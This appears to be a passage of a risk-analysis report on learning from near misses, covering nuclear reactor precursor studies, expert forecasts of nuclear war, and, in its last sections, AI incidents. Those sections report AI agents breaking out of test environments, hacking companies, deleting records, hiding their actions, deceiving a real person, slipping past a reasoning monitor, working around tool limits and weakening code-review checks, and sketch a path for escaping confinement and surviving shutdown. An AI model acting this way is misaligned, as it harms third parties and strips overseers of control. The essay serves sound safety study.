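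| Source of risk | Minarick and Kukielka | INPO |
|---|---|---|
| Three Mile Island accident, 1979 | 1 | 0.27 |
| Browns Ferry fire, 1975 | 0.39 | 0.0036 |
| Rancho Seco instrument failure, 1978 | 0.25 | 0.00036 |
| Everything else | about 0.3 | about 0.05 |
| Total | 1.9 | 0.33 |

The totals differ by a factor of six. Minogue thinks INPO got a factor of thirty by leaving out Three Mile Island and comparing the sums of the other probabilities. INPO had also averaged that accident over about 1,500 reactor-years of experience, much of it outside the study, without looking for precursors in the added years. It also counted repairs made after the accidents as reducing the risk.

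INPO had better arguments about individual incidents. It said that the models left out useful equipment and underestimated operators' ability to improvise. The owner of the La Crosse reactor in Wisconsin showed that the analysts had misunderstood the reactor's backup cooling, and correcting the mistake lowered one incident's probability from 1.8 percent to 0.012 percent.

The Browns Ferry fire began when an engineer used a candle to look for air leaks, and it disabled all the emergency core cooling of one reactor. Operators cooled the core with other pumps. Although the event was well documented, two groups of specialists gave estimates of its danger that differed by a factor of more than 100, partly because they disagreed about how far to trust such improvisation. Historians disagree about Petrov for much the same reason, and they have far less evidence about the equipment and the people.

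The estimate of 1.9 accidents in 432 reactor-years already includes Three Mile Island, the one accident that happened, so that accident doesn't confirm the estimate. A fairer test leaves it out and uses only the other incidents. Minarick and Kukielka's figures then predict about 0.95 accidents, a 61 percent chance of at least one, while INPO's predict about 0.06, a 5 percent chance. The accident therefore favors the higher estimate, but this evidence is weaker than the two percentages imply. The NRC began the program partly because of Three Mile Island, so the accident helped determine which years the analysts studied, much as the Cuban missile crisis led Hellman to study Cuba.

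### Counting the same accident several times

Adding up precursors also counts the same risk more than once. Suppose core damage requires two independent safeguards to fail together, each fails once in 1,000 demands, and there are a million demands. The expected number of accidents is one. But the record will contain about 1,000 failures of the first safeguard, each with a one in 1,000 chance that the second would have failed too, which adds up to one accident. The failures of the second safeguard add up to another, and the accident itself counts as a third, so the total is three.

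The sum is three times too high. With three safeguards, counting every combination of failures makes the sum seven times too high. Minarick and Kukielka acknowledged that their figure might be up to three times too high, and according to Minogue, other NRC staff thought the overestimate could be considerably larger. If the prediction of 0.95 accidents without Three Mile Island was three times too high, the chance of at least one accident would fall from 61 to 27 percent.

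NRC staff proposed dividing each accident sequence into a part that analysts count from experience and a part that they estimate. In the example, analysts could count failures of the first safeguard and multiply by the chance that the second fails, but then they could not also count failures of the second. They have to choose the division before looking at the data so that they can't pick the one that gives the answer they prefer.

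A related error is to add the full risk during an outage to the normal risk from a plant model that already allows for equipment being out of service. This counts part of the risk twice. Cottrell and colleagues therefore count only the difference between the risk with the equipment broken and the risk with it in its normal state. The NRC gives similar instructions for planned maintenance, which its current models already include.

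Adding the escalation probabilities of nuclear near misses risks the same mistake. An alarm that an officer stops and another occasion when an officer fails to stop an alarm may both be parts of the same imagined path to war, so the sum could count that path twice.

### The record after 1979

Later estimates were lower. After outside reviews, the analysts revised the first range to 0.13–0.35 percent per reactor-year. For 1980 and 1981, Minogue reports a preliminary figure of 0.025 percent, and Sattison (2004), in *Nuclear Accident Precursor Assessment*, gives 0.016 percent. Estimates from the plant risk models published by early 1983 averaged about 0.03 percent.

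American power reactors have run for roughly 4,500 reactor-years since 1979 without another core-damage accident, so the early rate clearly did not continue. At 0.17 percent per reactor-year, the bottom of the first range, the chance of going that long without an accident would be about one in 2,000. At 0.016 percent, it would be 49 percent.

That does not prove the early estimate was wrong when it was made. In an NRC memo of July 1982, *Board Notification (BN-82-75)*, Novak expected required changes to remove about 85 percent of the risk in the study. If they cut a rate of 0.17 percent by that much, the chance of no accident since would be 32 percent. The later record cannot show whether the estimate was too high or the changes worked, and some of both seems likely.

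Significant precursors also became rarer. The NRC's 2024 list has only four since 1990, the last in 2002, which is well within the NRC's (1999) goal of no more than one a year. But Sattison warns against inferring overall trends from the program's reports, because the models and selection rules kept changing.

The disasters at Chernobyl in 1986 and Fukushima in 2011 happened outside the program, so they do not test its figures directly. Fukushima does show that a precursor count can miss dangers such as earthquakes. An earthquake and tsunami led to meltdowns in three reactors there, but the NRC began including earthquakes in its analyses of all degraded equipment only in 2018.

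### Davis-Besse and Three Mile Island

On 24 September 1977, six weeks after the Davis-Besse reactor in Ohio first started, a false signal reduced the flow of feedwater. A relief valve on the reactor's cooling system opened nine times and then stuck open. Coolant was escaping, but a misleading gauge made the system look too full, so the operators cut back the emergency injection. The reactor was at only 9 percent power. After about twenty minutes, the operators found the open valve and closed another valve behind it.

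Eighteen months later, Three Mile Island was running at nearly full power when it lost its feedwater. A relief valve stuck open, the same kind of gauge misled the operators, and they too cut back the injection. They took more than two hours to close the second valve, and by then the core was overheating. Babcock & Wilcox had supplied both reactors, and one of its engineers had warned after Davis-Besse that operators needed clear instructions to keep the injection running, but the company had not sent them out.

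The precursor program would probably not have drawn much more attention to the warning from Davis-Besse. Even after Three Mile Island, its analysts gave the incident a conditional probability of only about one in a thousand, and it comes 44th in Minogue's ranking of the 52 most serious events. The same ranking includes a relief valve that stuck open at the Three Mile Island reactor on 29 March 1978, a day after the reactor first started up and almost exactly a year before the accident.

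The models' treatment of operator error helps explain the low score. In the power-loss example above, the path in which a relief valve sticks open and injection then fails contributes less than a thousandth of the total, because the model gives injection only a 0.059 percent chance of failing. That figure is far too low if operators are likely to turn injection down deliberately. Minogue writes that risk models could predict the general sequence of the Three Mile Island accident but did not handle this kind of operator error well.

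The operators' mistake was therefore the most useful evidence from Davis-Besse, and an engineer could recognize it as dangerous without calculating a probability. This supports Leveson's objection to models built on component failures. It is also a reason to study what officers believed and did during nuclear false alarms, even alarms that ended early.

### Whether the Concorde's warning was visible

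The Concorde shows that a technology can have a clean record and still be dangerous when exposure is small. It had flown so little that, as Hellman notes, a single crash in July 2000 turned it statistically from the safest airliner into the most dangerous. Earlier records of repeated tire failures and punctured fuel tanks had already shown the danger in the first half of the accident.

It was less obvious that the tires would cause a crash. Hellman also lists cracks that Air France found in the wings of four of its six Concordes the day before the crash, pieces of rudders and other control surfaces lost in flight, and 152 engine problems identified in 1998, 55 of them "significant risks". An analyst in 1999 would have had several possible accidents to investigate, and the tires stand out now partly because we know what caused the crash.

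Still, the tire record justified an urgent investigation and perhaps new tires or stronger tanks, even though no one could have predicted from it alone how soon a crash would come.

### What reactors have that deterrence lacks

The data on nuclear deterrence are much poorer. The NRC permanently stations inspectors at every plant and can impose severe penalties for hiding an incident, so Sattison considers compliance with the reporting law "virtually absolute". No outside body has similar access to nuclear forces, and NORAD stopped releasing even its counts of false alarms in the 1980s.

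Reactors are also numerous and fairly similar, so a failure at one is evidence about the others. An average across reactors can still hide large differences. Davis-Besse, for example, appears seven times on the NRC's list of significant precursors. Because there are only nine nuclear-armed states and a few serious rivalries, analysts would find it much harder to tell whether a crisis came from a general danger or from something peculiar to two governments.

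Engineers can test a feedwater pump every month to see whether it delivers water. A crisis has no clear pass or fail, and no test can reproduce a president's decision to launch in response to a convincing warning.

Reactor analysts have had accidents to learn from. Three Mile Island exposed an operator error that their models handled badly, and it led to new procedures, training and equipment. A model of nuclear war could omit something equally important without any comparable event to reveal it.

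## Expert forecasts and experiments on judging near misses

Every model of nuclear war needs an escalation probability. Hellman, and later Barrett, Baum and Hostetler, had to estimate it largely from their own judgment. Several researchers have tried to improve on this by asking more people.

### Surveys of specialists

For *The Lugar Survey on Proliferation Threats and Responses*, Lugar (2005) wrote to 132 security specialists, and 85 replied. He asked them for the probability of "an attack involving a nuclear explosion" somewhere in the world. The median answer was 10 percent for the next five years and 20 percent for the next ten. For terrorism, the 2013 false-alarm model used the most common answer, 5 percent, rather than the median. Because 79 percent of the respondents thought terrorists were more likely than a government to carry out such an attack, the survey is mainly evidence about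 fear of nuclear terrorism.

No such attack happened in those ten years. The four people who had answered 100 percent were therefore wrong, but the result hardly counts against the median, because an event with a 20 percent chance fails to happen four times out of five. Someone who had considered 20 percent and 1 percent equally likely to be the right figure should now be only 55 percent sure of the lower one. In December 2009, Arms Control Wonk remarked that 2010 would have to be a gruesome year for the five-year estimates to be valid. This remark is unfair to the nuclear estimate but less unfair to the survey as a whole, because Lugar had suggested that the combined chance of a nuclear, biological, chemical or radiological attack within five years was as high as 50 percent.

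Scouras argues in *Framing the Questions* that the most important result of Lugar's survey is that the ten-year answers ranged from 0 to 100 percent. He objects that Lugar did nothing to control for bias and did not collect the respondents' reasoning. He also notes that individual estimates of nuclear risk tend to cluster at 1 percent or 50 percent. For example, William Perry put the risk of nuclear terrorism within a decade at 50 percent, while David Albright put it at less than 1 percent. If people are drawn to these numbers, agreement on a risk of 1 percent a year is weaker evidence than it seems.

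The largest survey of nuclear specialists is more careful. In *Can Humanity Achieve a Century of Nuclear Peace?*, Williams, Karger and colleagues (2024) asked 110 specialists and 41 superforecasters, people with outstanding records in tournaments for forecasting world events, for the probability that nuclear weapons would kill more than 10 million people within a five-year period by 2045. The median answer was 5 percent among specialists, 1 percent among superforecasters, and 10 percent in a separate sample of 401 members of the public. The middle half of the specialists' answers ran from 1 to 18.5 percent, a much wider range than the gap between the specialist and superforecaster medians.

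The threshold of 10 million deaths excludes the use of a single battlefield weapon and perhaps a small regional war, so these figures should be lower than estimates of any nuclear use. Williams and colleagues also list earlier surveys with other thresholds. In 1997 the psychologist Philip Tetlock asked eleven nuclear specialists how likely it was that anyone would use nuclear weapons in combat within 50 years. Their median answer was 29 percent, compared with 30 percent for twenty-three people without specialist training.

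In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute, which also took part in the 2024 survey, ran a tournament on catastrophic risks. The institute's *What do XPT forecasts tell us about nuclear risk?* reports that the 12 specialists among the 169 forecasters gave a median chance of 8 percent that nuclear weapons would reduce the human population by at least a tenth by 2100. The median of 88 superforecasters was 4 percent.

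### An average of unlike things

In Rethink Priorities' *How likely is a nuclear exchange between the US and Russia?* (2019), Luisa Rodriguez combined surveys, forecasts and historical evidence to estimate the risk of nuclear war. Her estimates were 1.1 percent a year for any nuclear war and 0.38 percent a year for one between the United States and Russia. Other writers often quote these estimates.

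The second matches a simple average of three yearly rates: 0.9 percent from the false-alarm model, 0.24 percent from a 2015 poll of 50 security experts, and 0.01 percent from superforecasters in 2018. The false-alarm model accounts for nearly four fifths of the sum of the three. A geometric average, which is less sensitive to the highest value, would give 0.13 percent.

The first figure seems to be a similar average of four rates. One comes from the Lugar survey, although most of its respondents expected terrorists rather than states to attack. Another counts the bombings of 1945 as one nuclear war in 74 years, even though only one country had the bomb at the time. Rodriguez warns that her results are "deceptively precise", and they are best read as a summary of what people had estimated by 2019.

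Such figures also change easily when others cite them. Williams and colleagues cite another question from the 2015 poll, about the probability of a nuclear conflict deadlier than the Second World War. They give the median answer as 5 percent over 25 years in their text, but as 6.8 percent by 2030 in their table.

### Forecasts during the war in Ukraine

In March 2022, the month after Russia invaded Ukraine, the forecasting group Samotsvety (2022) gave an average estimate of about 0.01 percent for the chance of a nuclear weapon hitting London within a month. Individual forecasts varied widely. According to the Carnegie Endowment's *Forecasting Nuclear Escalation Risks* (2025), eight forecasters with excellent records estimated a Londoner's chance of dying in such an attack that month, and the highest estimate, 0.02 percent, was four million times the lowest.

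By October the group was more worried. Sempere and Yagudin (2022), in *Samotsvety nuclear risk update October 2022*, give a 16 percent chance that Russia would use a nuclear weapon in Ukraine within a year. If it did, they put the chance of nuclear conflict spreading beyond Ukraine at 9.6 percent, and the chance that London would then be hit at 23 percent. Multiplying the three gives about a 0.36 percent chance that all of this would happen.

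Other groups gave similar figures for Ukraine that autumn. In the RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Will Russia test or use a nuclear weapon in the next month?* (2022), 129 forecasters put the chance at 7.7 percent. UnHerd (2022) reported that forecasters at the Swift Centre thought Russia was unlikely to lose all of the Kherson and Zaporizhia regions, but that if it did, they put the chance of a nuclear attack in the following month at 3.2 percent.

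The American intelligence estimate of 50 percent was conditional too, applying if Ukraine encircled the Russian troops in Kherson, according to the Carnegie Endowment, which cites Woodward. The troops withdrew that November without being encircled, so the absence of nuclear use does not show that the estimate was wrong. Encirclement is also more desperate than retreat, which may explain part of the gap between 50 percent and 3.2 percent, but probably not all.

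| Forecasters and date | Event and period | Forecast | Yearly rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 nuclear specialists, 1997 | Use in combat within 50 years | 29% | 0.7% |
| 79 security specialists, 2005 | Nuclear attack by anyone within 10 years | 20% | 2.2% |
| Superforecasters, 2018 | Attack by a state that kills at least one person before 2021 | 1% | 0.4% |
| 12 specialists, 2022 | Loss of a tenth of humanity by 2100 | 8% | 0.1% |
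| 88 superforecasters, 2022 | The same | 4% | 0.05% |
| Samotsvety, October 2022 | Russian use in Ukraine within a month | 5.3% | not converted |
| Samotsvety, October 2022 | Russian use in Ukraine within a year | 16% | 16%, for that year only |
| RAND's forecasters, October 2022 | Russian test or use within a month | 7.7% | not converted |
| Swift Centre, October 2022 | Attack in the month after Russia loses two regions | 3.2% | not converted |
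| 110 specialists, 2024 | More than 10 million deaths by 2045 | 5% | 0.25% |
| 41 superforecasters, 2024 | The same | 1% | 0.05% |
| 401 members of the public, 2024 | The same | 10% | 0.5% |

Converting the long forecasts to yearly rates requires only the usual assumption that the risk is constant. That assumption fails badly for a month in the middle of a crisis. A constant risk of 5.3 percent a month would add up to 48 percent over a year, but the same forecasters gave 16 percent for the year because they expected the danger to pass or at least to fall.

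*Russia-Ukraine Conflict*, a forecasting report from the same year, puts the chance of a full-scale nuclear war beginning in 2022 at 0.35 percent. Its forecasters thought the most likely cause was an accident or a false alarm.

### Why a good record does not settle it

The superforecasters have earned some trust by beating specialists and intelligence analysts on many questions about world politics. But most of the evidence for their skill comes from questions that closed within one to six months and concerned events that happen fairly often. Scoblic and Mandel, writing for CNN (2022), point out that good forecasters usually start from how often an event has happened before, and for nuclear war that number is zero. A nuclear policy scholar who had organized forecasting contests for other experts argued similarly on the forecasting site Metaculus that the only war in which anyone used nuclear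 weapons has few lessons for the present.

We also can't judge how well forecasters estimate very small probabilities from their record on ordinary questions. Suppose a forecaster says 0.1 percent whenever the true chance is 1 percent. By the rule of three, we would need about 300 independent forecasts like this, with no event in any of them, to show that the true chance was below 1 percent. The standard scoring method, which squares the error, gives nearly the same score to different small probabilities. If the event doesn't happen, a forecast of 1 percent scores 0.0001 and a forecast of 5 percent scores 0.0025.

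Waiting will not settle which group is right either. If there is no nuclear catastrophe by 2045, that will favor the superforecasters' 1 percent over the specialists' 5 percent by only 1.04 to one. Williams and colleagues included questions that close in 2026 and 2030, such as whether Iran will acquire nuclear weapons. The answers will show who understands the events that might lead to a nuclear war, but not who is right about the final steps from those events to war.

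Nobody knows why the specialists are more pessimistic. People who fear nuclear war may be more likely to become specialists, or specialists may find it easier to imagine how a war could start. In the 2024 survey, specialists at advocacy organizations tended to give higher estimates and those with government ties lower ones, but the samples were too small to rule out chance. The superforecasters may have given more weight to the long record without nuclear use. They also spent more time on the survey's two rounds, about 13 hours compared with the specialists' 7.5, although more time can't make up for missing evidence.

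Participants' views on deterrence explained surprisingly little about their estimates. Specialists who considered deterrence inherently fragile gave somewhat higher estimates than those who thought it could be robust, while superforecasters showed the reverse pattern. Neither difference was statistically significant. The dispute between Waltz and Sagan should matter a great deal to estimates of the risk, so many participants may have chosen their numbers on some other basis.

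Williams and colleagues used the false-alarm model's definition of an inadvertent attack in one question, so the answers can be compared directly with the model. The median specialist put the chance of an inadvertent nuclear detonation before 2030 at 1.3 percent, or about 0.2 percent a year. The median superforecaster put it at 0.1 percent, or about 0.02 percent a year. Although these forecasts cover all countries, the specialists' figure is roughly a quarter of the model's median for the United States and Russia alone, and the superforecasters' is roughly a fiftieth. The main reason for the gap may be the model's uniform distributions, which make a launch on a convincing alarm quite likely.

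### Escalation, one step at a time

The Carnegie Endowment's study estimated the probability of escalation directly. In three workshops in 2024, 36 specialists and skilled forecasters considered hypothetical crises set in 2029 between the United States and North Korea, Russia or China. Each crisis began with 25 deaths. The participants estimated the chance of moving up each step of an escalation ladder: 100 more deaths, a nuclear alert by the adversary, nuclear use by the adversary in the region, nuclear use by the United States, and a nuclear attack on an American state. They could also add paths that skipped steps.

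For one of the Chinese scenarios, participants' estimates of the probability of a nuclear attack on an American state differed by twenty orders of magnitude. If the crisis happened once a second, the average wait for such an attack would be eleven seconds by one participant's estimate and more than 2,000 times the age of the universe by another's.

Much of this comes from multiplying the probabilities. Giving each of the five steps a 10 percent chance yields a total of one in 100,000, and giving each 1 percent yields one in ten billion. Someone who thinks the total is about 1 percent would have to give every step around 40 percent, which may feel too high for each step considered alone. Long chains can therefore lower an estimate unintentionally.

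The participants said they were very unsure how a crisis would unfold, but they gave confident estimates. On average, each assigned 70 to 75 percent of the risk of an attack on an American state to just one of sixteen possible paths. They disagreed about which path was most likely, choosing at least five different ones in every scenario. In one North Korean crisis, one participant was almost certain that any such attack would come directly from the opening incident, while another was certain that it would come only after every intermediate step.

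The study found no relationship between expertise and the estimates. This doesn't contradict the 2024 survey, because a fivefold difference between groups would be hard to see among 36 people whose answers vary by factors of millions. The respondents agreed more about what would follow the first nuclear use. In about two thirds of the answers, the war was most likely to stop there and least likely to reach an American state. This is compatible with the 10 to 50 percent chance that Hellman chose in 2008 for nuclear use escalating to full-scale war, but it does not narrow his range.

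### The case against giving numbers

In *How not to estimate the likelihood of nuclear war* (Brookings, October 2022), Nelson and Montgomery reject attempts to estimate that likelihood. They argue that past nuclear wars are too rare to provide a frequency, and that Bayesian methods only help people adjust their own opinions. When two people with the same information disagree, as Kennedy and Bundy did about Cuba, nothing can show which of them is right. They quote the economist Alain Enthoven's reply to an Air Force general: "General, I've fought just as many nuclear wars as you have."

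Their best argument is that the available evidence is biased toward higher estimates. Russian leaders gain from making threats in public, while efforts to calm a crisis often happen in private, so outsiders miss many of the reasons to lower their estimates. Repeating the same threat can also push estimates up again, even though nothing has changed.

They recommend making relative statements, such as that nuclear war is more likely today than it was yesterday, and examining how it could happen. But relative statements also need evidence, and vague words can mislead. Williams and colleagues recall that in 1961 the US Joint Chiefs of Staff gave the Bay of Pigs invasion of Cuba a 30 percent chance of success. Kennedy was told it had "a fair chance" and reportedly took this to mean that the odds were good.

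Officials also reason with probabilities, even when analysts don't supply them. In early 2025 Antony Blinken, then secretary of state, said the United States had been reluctant to send Ukraine long-range weapons partly because a rise in the risk from 5 to 15 percent would be extremely serious. Nelson and Montgomery are right that no one can verify such figures. But giving a range, as the workshops did, rather than a single number at least lets others see how large the disagreement is.

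### Splitting one outcome into many

Psychologists have found that the same person's estimate can depend on how the question is asked, which is another reason for caution. In 2001 Tetlock and the political scientist Richard Ned Lebow published experiments on this in *Poking Counterfactual Holes in Covering Laws*. In one, specialists judged, for successive dates in the Cuban missile crisis, the chance that it would still end peacefully and the chance that it would end more violently.

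The two chances should add up to 100 percent. When the specialists judged all the violent endings as a single group, the total was close to that. But when they judged six narrower groups of violent endings separately, distinguishing, for example, conventional from nuclear war and fighting in the Caribbean from fighting elsewhere, the total rose well above 100 percent. As a hypothetical example, a person might give violent endings a 30 percent chance as a whole but give each of the six groups 10 percent, for a total of 60 percent.

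Tetlock and Lebow also found that specialists who preferred simple, settled explanations were quicker to dismiss the idea that history could easily have gone another way. More open-minded specialists resisted that error but were more prone to assigning too much probability to too many imagined outcomes.

The experiment shows that the answers were inconsistent, but not which answer was closer to the truth. The participants all knew that the crisis had ended peacefully, which can make that ending seem more likely than it was. Thinking about specific alternatives may correct some of this hindsight bias before such thinking starts to exaggerate the danger.

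In a model with many branches, such as the 14 scenarios of Baum and colleagues, asking people to estimate the probability of each branch separately and then adding the answers could easily give too high a total. Dividing a single path into many steps can have the opposite effect, as in the Carnegie workshops. One check is to ask people for the total as well as the parts, and have them reconcile the two before anyone uses either.

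### When luck looks like skill

Robin Dillon and Catherine Tinsley, of Georgetown University, studied how people judge a near miss once they know how it ended. For *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk* (2008), they had students, NASA employees and contractors read about the manager of an unmanned space mission. The manager made the same questionable decisions in all three versions of the story. In one the mission succeeded, in another it failed, and in the third a serious problem arose but luck saved the spacecraft.

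Participants rated the manager who had been lucky about the same as the one whose mission had simply succeeded, and both higher than the one who had failed. The managers had made identical decisions, so participants were rewarding luck. In a related experiment, participants controlled a simulated Mars rover and chose whether to drive through a storm. Those who knew that earlier rovers had survived similar storms took the risk more often, although everyone had the same information about the probability of damage.

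In *How Near-Miss Events Amplify or Attenuate Risky Decision Making* (2012), Tinsley, Dillon and Matthew Cronin showed that the effect can reverse. People who saw a near miss as a disaster that did not occur underestimated the danger afterwards and took fewer precautions. Those who saw it as a disaster that almost happened, for instance because the description included damage close by, took more precautions. The pattern held for decisions about evacuating before a hurricane, taking a Caribbean cruise in hurricane season and drilling for oil in deep water, and among people with different amounts of experience of the hazard.

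These were mostly decisions on paper, and the same group of researchers ran the tests. Some evidence from real organizations supports their findings. In a 2016 study of American airlines from 1990 to 2007, Peter Madsen, Dillon and Tinsley found that airlines became safer after accidents and after near misses with obvious signs of danger, but not after near misses that lacked such signs.

Nuclear incidents are easy to describe either way. Rodriguez noticed that in many accounts of false alarms, officers found no other evidence of an attack and declared the warning false. She took this as weak evidence that the safeguards work. Lewis and colleagues emphasize the individuals who broke protocol and describe the same history as luck. The experiments suggest that people who read Rodriguez's description will worry too little if luck was decisive. The description by Lewis and colleagues may lead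 readers to worry too much if several safeguards were still in place.

But the experimenters knew the role of luck, because they had written it into the story or set the odds. Historians dispute how much luck mattered in Petrov's alarm and the B-59 incident. Treating a near miss as a success is an error only if chance prevented the disaster, and it can be reasonable if a reliable barrier did. The experiments therefore give no general reason to raise or lower estimates of nuclear risk. An analyst could still reduce the effect of wording by giving experts a list of the barriers that held, failed or were never reached, instead of a story about a hero.

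The specialists in the 2024 survey disagreed even about a severe hypothetical near miss. Williams and colleagues asked how an accidental nuclear explosion before 2030 would change their forecast of a catastrophe by 2045. About half would raise it, but the median specialist would leave it unchanged, and roughly 15 percent of all participants would lower it. Those who would lower it expected governments to take the accident as a warning and act.

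## Which AI incidents count as near misses

AI, too, has yet to cause a catastrophe on the scale of a nuclear war, but it has done a great deal of smaller harm. The AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported harms, added 148 entries between May and July 2026. *AI Incident Roundup* (Atherton, 2026) lists suicides that allegedly followed conversations with chatbots, wrongful arrests after facial recognition errors, a driverless taxi that hit two pedestrians in China, and 27 entries on scams and impersonation.

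Most of these harms are not early stages of anything larger. Voice-cloning fraud, for example, is a real crime, but it has no path to mass death. Such a path is easier to imagine for cybersecurity and AI agents (programs that carry out tasks on their own), but only 11 of the 148 entries are about either. Counting every AI harm as a near miss would be like counting every army truck accident as a near miss for nuclear war.

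### Incidents and hazards

The OECD, an organization of mostly wealthy countries, has published the most widely used definitions of AI incidents. Its paper *Defining AI incidents and related terms* (Perset and Aranda, 2024) separates events that caused harm from events that could have.

| Term | What it requires |
|---|---|
| AI incident | Actual harm to health, critical infrastructure, legal rights, property, communities or the environment |
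| Serious AI incident | A death, or serious harm of one of these kinds |
| AI disaster | A serious incident that disrupts a community or society and may exceed its capacity to cope |
| AI hazard | An event that could plausibly lead to an AI incident |
| Serious AI hazard | An event that could plausibly lead to a serious incident or a disaster |

They classify near misses as hazards, but they include near misses for any incident, even one that injures a single person. Even a serious hazard may have threatened only one life. Something can also count as a hazard before any step toward harm has occurred. For example, one of the December 2026 entries in the OECD's monitor of AI incidents and hazards is a former OpenAI researcher's warning that advanced AI could make asset prices collapse.

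The definitions also separate events that belong together when estimating the risk of catastrophe. The Soviet missile that killed Rudolf Anderson over Cuba in 1962 did harm and was also a step toward nuclear war. An AI agent that breaks into a company may similarly cause an incident and also be a step toward something much worse.

The test for nuclear near misses works better for AI incidents. It identifies which steps toward a named catastrophe had already happened and what stopped the rest. According to the news site SOFX, the AI company Anthropic has named eight paths to catastrophic sabotage by a model, such as the model copying itself to outside servers or running unnoticed inside the company that made it.

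Suppose the catastrophe is that an AI agent does enormous damage before anyone can shut it down. One path would have five steps: the agent leaves the environment meant to confine it, enters other people's computers, goes unnoticed long enough to act, secures copies or access that would survive a shutdown, and reaches something on which very many lives depend. This list is illustrative, and the path could be divided differently, but it lets us compare cases.

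### The false tip in Philadelphia

On 18 July 2026, Anthropic's model Claude Haiku 4.5 was inventing and performing example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. On a Philadelphia police site about unsolved murders, it filled in the tip form, claiming it might have seen someone matching the description, although the site gave no description. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that the police later found the tip in their records, marked as spam and not forwarded to investigators.

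Anthropic's instructions ruled out logging in, making purchases and several other actions, but not submitting forms, so there was no safeguard at that point. The spam label protected the investigation, but Anthropic had nothing to do with the label. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) reports that the company discovered the tip on 28 September, 72 days after the model sent it. The police heard about it in October and called the delay "unacceptable".

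A more convincing tip could have wasted detectives' time or cast suspicion on an innocent person, so the case fits the OECD's definition of a hazard. But none of the five steps had happened. The model had permission to use the web and did not break into anything. The case is more useful as evidence about detection, because the same monitoring might have taken just as long to find something worse.

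Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes the false tip along with cases in which models ran commands on an outside server, reached data that required a fee or an access token, and got around limits on one of their own tools. Anthropic judged that these cases had minimal real-world impact and attributed most of them to "persistence", meaning the model works around a restriction when it should stop. This tendency matters more for catastrophe than the false tip does, because an agent that stopped at every restriction would not get past the first step toward one.

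### Agents that reached other companies

The clearest near miss so far involved two models from OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT. *OpenAI says its AI models secretly broke out* (Kahn and Forlini, 2026) reported on 21 July that the models had left a closed test environment and broken into Hugging Face. Hugging Face is a digital library of AI models and software, and the models had correctly inferred that it held the answers to their test, according to Michigan Public's *Why did OpenAI's and Anthropic's AI models hack other companies?* (2026).

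Two models can run as a large number of separate agents. The Jerusalem Post reports that METR and Redwood Research, which investigated the breach, counted more than 700 agents that took part. Insurance Journal's *OpenAI Report Says Its Network Was Hacked* (2026) adds that during internal tests some agents worked together, tampered with OpenAI's systems or tried to hide what they were doing.

The agents had therefore completed the first two steps and much of the third. Hugging Face detected the intrusion with its own AI models, while OpenAI did not notice until well after the threat was contained. The safeguard that worked was the victim's, and a target with weaker security might have taken much longer to notice. There is no public evidence that the agents tried to survive a shutdown or to reach anything that lives depended on. They were trying to get test answers, and this narrow aim probably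 limited the damage as much as any safeguard did.

The disclosure led Anthropic to search its own records. Fortune (2026) reports that Anthropic reviewed 141,006 test runs in which its models could have reached the internet, and found three incidents. In August it found a fourth, from January, in a set of runs that the first search had missed. All four happened in hacking exercises from the same outside partner. According to their instructions, the models had no internet access, but a setup error had left it available. Anthropic describes the incidents in a September assessment.

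| Model | What it did | How it treated signs that the target was real |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | Published harmful software that 15 outside systems installed, then entered a security company's database | Kept stating that it was in a simulation |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Attacked a real company with a name like its fictional target's, copied user data and deleted records | Recognized that the company was real but assumed it was part of the exercise |
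| Internal research model | Broke into unrelated parties' accounts | Took the internet for a replica, then realized its mistake and stopped |
| Early Claude Opus 4.6 | Broke into other parties' systems after it could not abort its task | Not yet studied in depth |

These cases are the reverse of NORAD's training-tape alarm, because the models had access to real computers but had been told that everything was simulated.

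The models also completed the first two steps, although the way out was already open. Anthropic found no sign that they coordinated, hid evidence or pursued any goal beyond the exercise. The Mythos 5 case is the most worrying because it suggests a second path to catastrophe that doesn't require an agent to resist shutdown. Harmful software in a public repository can spread to computers that the agent never chose. It seems to have been mostly luck that only 15 systems installed it and that none of them controlled anything vital. It also seems to have been mostly luck that a company shared its name with a fictional target.

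Anthropic could directly test how much luck was involved in one incident. The internal research model stopped its attack as soon as it realized that the target was real, but when researchers restarted it from different points in the same run, it continued the attack most of the time, so its stopping was not a reliable safeguard. Historians cannot rerun the night of Petrov's alarm to see what he or another officer would do.

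The company's usual filters against hacking were off, as is standard in such exercises, so the incidents did not test this barrier. Anthropic later ran its safeguards on the records. The filters that come with one of its public models would have blocked the three incidents from July. A separate monitor that reads the models' reasoning after the fact would have missed Mythos 5, because the model's mistaken reasoning also led the monitor to classify the environment as simulated.

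The UK's AI Security Institute, a government laboratory, had a similar case with the same model. It had deliberately left internet access on, as was its normal practice at the time. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 went beyond the intended scope in 9 of 43 runs and affected real people and organizations. According to KRDO, the institute said it had never before seen unprompted deception this severe aimed at a real person, but it found no evidence of real-world harm.

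### Staged tests and real use

Many alarming stories about AI come from experiments in which nothing real was at stake. In 2025, Anthropic published simulations in which models took harmful actions, such as leaking sensitive information to competitors, but said it had not seen this behavior in real deployments. Such tests are closer to war games like Proud Prophet than to near misses. They are evidence of what a model might do at a certain step, but they don't show that any model has reached that step in real use.

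It is hard to know how well that evidence applies to real use. In the same experiments, Claude misbehaved more when it said the situation was real than when it said it was in a test, which suggests that tests understate the danger. Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, found the opposite at OpenAI. They compared how agents responded to warnings, restrictions and obstacles in safety tests and in comparable real use, and all six models did worse in the tests.

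Hsu and Arnesen also found that telling a model the purpose of a test changed its results significantly, while telling it only that it was being tested did not. Giving the wrong purpose shifted the results in the opposite direction from giving the right one. The gap between tests and real use may depend on what the model thinks the examiner wants, in which case no single correction would suit every test.

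Records of real use avoid this problem. In *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, Zhang (2026) used a language model to review 8,600 sessions in which agents wrote software for real users. In a public collection of sessions, agents seriously weakened checks on their work without permission 1.9 percent of the time, for example by adding code to a project's main version without approval. In sessions from Transluce, Zhang's own organization, the figure rounded to zero. The difference shows how much the rate depends on who uses the agents and for what.

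An agent that evades review has weakened a barrier, and sabotaging critical code is one of Anthropic's eight paths. But most of these agents seem to have been trying to make their work look finished. At a rate of 1.9 percent, a million sessions would contain 19,000 serious cases, and few if any of them would be near misses for a catastrophe.

### How the record is made

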